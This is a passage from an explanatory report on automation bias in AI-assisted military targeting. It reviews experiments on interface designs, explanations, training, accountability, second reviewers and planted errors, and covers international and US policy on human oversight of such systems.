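|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

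The forcing designs reduced deference to wrong suggestions, but participants still did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. The designs also seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points on the meals where the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design, so the five-point loss could be due to chance.

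Suppose the same changes occurred in targeting, and 5 per cent of nominations were wrong. Out of every 100 nominations, forcing would stop about 0.8 more mistaken strikes and almost five more valid ones. Forcing would be worthwhile only if a mistaken strike were at least about six times as bad as a missed valid one. Many people would accept that ratio, but a commander should know that he is giving up valid strikes to prevent mistaken ones.

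Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so there is no sign that answering first works better than a simple delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simple ones. Across all designs, people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong. A unit that can change its own settings may therefore switch off the features that help most. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the first group improved from 2 to 11 per cent correct on the full task of finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. The others went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change.

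Even a 30-second wait on each of 500 recommendations a day adds up to more than four hours of staff time.

A "reflection machine" is a program that interrupts people with a question instead of a delay. After an analyst labels a man in footage a "fighter", as recommended, the program might ask her what would look different if he were a baker. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such programs, along with systems that present "defeaters", the term in epistemology for reasons that undermine a belief, so that the analyst sees grounds for doubting a recommendation. They expect both tools to reduce automation bias by adding friction, which fits their moral argument that a person should consider the case against a killing.

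Research on reflection machines has mostly tested whether programmers can build them. *Reflection Machines* (Cornelissen, van Eerdt and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that produced reasonable questions about medical and legal decisions with very little specialist knowledge, but leaves its effect on users' decisions to later research. The meal experiment gives some reason for optimism because it also interrupted quick judgments, but its participants answered only about two dozen questions. An analyst who sees the same kind of prompt a hundred times a day may learn to type anything just to dismiss it.

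### Showing confidence and sources

An officer cannot tell from a system's overall reliability which of its recommendations to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting ice on an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its changing confidence in its current judgment. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their response to the ice when that response was not working.

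Doctors in the trial of traffic-light signals also did better with a warning about the particular case. But in the meal experiment, a message showing the AI's confidence when it was low made no significant difference. The closest military evidence is the experiment on the combat identification device, where participants were told how reliable a type of signal was but not the level of confidence in a particular identification.

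A confidence display can help only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, the system marks 20 as uncertain, and six of the errors are among those 20. A reviewer who concentrates on the uncertain cases can find most of the errors by checking a fifth of the recommendations. But because the other four errors aren't marked as uncertain, she may check them less carefully than she would have without the display.

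Old data can produce errors without any sign of uncertainty. The database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a program that relied on the entry could have given a wrong result with a high confidence score. The date of the latest image that someone had compared with the entry would have been more useful than a confidence percentage. The date would be easy to display, but a force would first have to record it.

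### Explanations

An explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, though people often expect it to expose bad advice by letting them check the reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this happens because people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and do not study its content.

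Explanations work better when they make checking easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Overreliance fell when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's mistakes easy to spot. In a target folder, a link to one recorded call that an analyst can play would be easier to check than a statement that a man's "network similarity" to known fighters is 0.87, which the analyst could check only by repeating the analysis.

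Explanations also help only if people want to read them. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. More participants overrode the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, so they seem to have been avoiding a moral problem rather than extra reading. An officer under pressure to produce strikes might skip an optional explanation for the same reason. Making it compulsory to open the explanation would remove that choice, but the officer would still be under pressure to produce strikes.

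The best military test is the part of *Black Box Warfare* in which participants received more information about each proposed strike. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security described this as a separate second experiment, with three items of source data in each scenario. The added information narrowed the gap in approval between software and human sources. According to the study's abstract, explanations reduced the aversion to algorithms, but co-author Shereshevsky writes that they eliminated the gap.

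According to the abstract, the explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but a narrower gap alone cannot show this. In an invented example, officers approve 70 per cent of strikes proposed by analysts and 60 per cent of those proposed by software. The gap closes if explanations raise approval of the software's strikes to 70 per cent, but also if they lower approval of the analysts' strikes to 60 per cent. If the reader's description is right, both groups in the second experiment saw source data, so either could have happened.

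Only a test that includes nominations known to be wrong could show whether officers' judgment improved. The source data should reveal the mistake in some cases and mislead in others, because three items from one phone record can look like three separate pieces of evidence.

### Training with failures, and accountability

Letting people experience a system's failures during training may change their behaviour more than telling them that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* with 24 people who diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they still did not check everything necessary. A few participants followed a wrong diagnosis, which is known as a commission error. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the training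 prevented these errors.

A force could do the same fairly cheaply by including system errors in exercises, although the errors would have to be realistic and the practice would take time from other training. The errors would also have to teach operators when the system is likely to fail. A Patriot crew that had practised with false missile symbols might have learned which flight paths produce them, which is more useful than a general sense that the computer makes mistakes. Too many failures in training could also lead operators to distrust a system that is much more reliable in use, as the students who looked for camouflaged soldiers came to distrust their aid after seeing its errors.

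The evidence that general instruction helps is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course but still scored lower when given flawed advice, and Kahn and colleagues could not prove that training explained the West Point cadets' results. CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. An examination would be a better safeguard if it measured how many of a system's mistakes candidates catch as well as what they know about AI.

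Accountability gives people a reason to put more effort into checking their decisions, because they expect to have to justify them. It had no significant effect on the airline pilots in the 1998 experiment, but in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students in a simulated cockpit made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

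The experimenters who tested the students knew the right answer to every question. A headquarters usually doesn't, and it may hold officers accountable for what it can see, such as the number of strikes or a target who escaped. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. This would make it harder to blame the software. It would improve checking only if the named person expected someone to investigate approved strikes that looked successful, and such investigations are expensive.

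### Second reviewers and planted errors

A second reviewer adds little if she reads the same evidence as the first and it misleads both. In an invented example, half of a system's errors are visible in the evidence folder, while for the other half the folder appears to support the system's wrong recommendation. A reviewer who relies on the folder catches 80 per cent of the visible errors and 10 per cent of the others. A colleague with a separate source, such as an informant, catches 45 per cent of each kind. Working alone, each reviewer therefore catches 45 per cent of all errors.

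| Who reviews the nomination | Visible errors caught | Other errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with the folder | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Two people with the same folder | 96% | 19% | 58% |
| One with the folder, one with another source | 89% | 51% | 70% |

The table assumes that the reviewers do not influence each other. Skitka's pairs of students, who shared a set of instruments, did no better than students working alone, and some second readers of mammograms could see the first reader's opinion. A force would therefore have to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second and find the second a separate source of evidence. Neither study tested a second reviewer with separate evidence, and neither involved strikes. This remedy is the most burdensome, because informants and recent images are scarce and it delays every strike on a valid target.

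Yee-Kuang Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, wants governments to strengthen "challenge functions", in which people question a group's assumptions. A designated challenger can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the group's information, but if that information is misleading and she has nothing else to go on, it can mislead her too.

Planted errors measure whether reviewers are paying attention. They might also counter the loss of vigilance that a reliable system can cause, a danger described in *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College.

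Airports already use a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and screeners are told afterwards that the weapon was fake. This might help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later reported that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback reduced these misses. The rarity of targets had changed how much evidence people wanted before they reported one, not how well they could distinguish targets from other objects. Practice of this kind would therefore make reviewers more willing to reject nominations in general, including valid ones.

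Planting errors in an algorithm's recommendations would test only whether reviewers can catch similar errors. If the planted errors are absurd, such as a tank in a swimming pool, a high score will not show whether reviewers would notice the algorithm mistaking a baker for a fighter because their phone records are similar.

Suppose a cell reviews 500 recommendations a day, and one in every 100 is a false one planted to test reviewers. The cell will have reviewed 100 plants after 20 days. If its reviewers catch 70, their true detection rate is probably between about 60 and 78 per cent. A single reviewer who handles 100 recommendations a day would need 100 days to reach the same precision. The gravest risk is that a planted nomination gets through and somebody attacks the target. The software would have to block every plant automatically before it reached a commander, and a force would have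 to be very sure that the block worked before planting recommendations outside exercises.

### What the rules require

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision covers military AI in general, including decision support, but is not legally binding. A state could meet it with either a lecture or exercises in which the system fails. Only the exercises resemble a remedy that has changed how people check a system's output, and the evidence for that remedy comes from a very small experiment.

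A group of government experts in Geneva has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's working draft of December 2025, includes a clause on measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" but does not name any. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, describes automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control over weapons.

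According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate" in the passage on bias. The older wording was closer to what the experiments support, because a force must try to detect a bias before it can know whether it has prevented it.

Drafting continued after the December text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised text from June 2026, draft reports from July and September, and a final report. In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to preserve references to preventing and mitigating bias. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) supported paragraphs in the July draft that required human judgement and control, and predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems. Explainability has had mixed results as a remedy, since explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong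 advice. The case for traceability is stronger, because investigators need a record of what staff saw, but no experiment shows that it makes reviewers more careful.

The experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In November 2026 the convention's review conference gave them two more years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Although 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, so the wording on automation bias still creates no legal duty.

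Even a binding version might not cover most of the software in targeting cells, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Automation bias could affect a commander's decision to activate such a weapon, but nobody reviews each target before the attack, so second reviewers and planted nominations could not be used at that stage.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, has a similar limit. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not decision-support systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions that identify and rank potential targets for an operator. The directive can therefore apply to a missile battery that ranks aircraft on a screen, but not to separate software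 that ranks buildings for a planning staff. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not specify what share of the system's errors those operators must be able to catch.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive, in part by requiring operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. For 500 targets a day, three five-minute reviews of each would take 125 hours, a full day's work for about 16 people, which a force could staff. But the proposal sets neither a minimum review time nor a test of whether reviews catch mistakes, so a unit could claim to comply by reviewing each target three times for 20 seconds.
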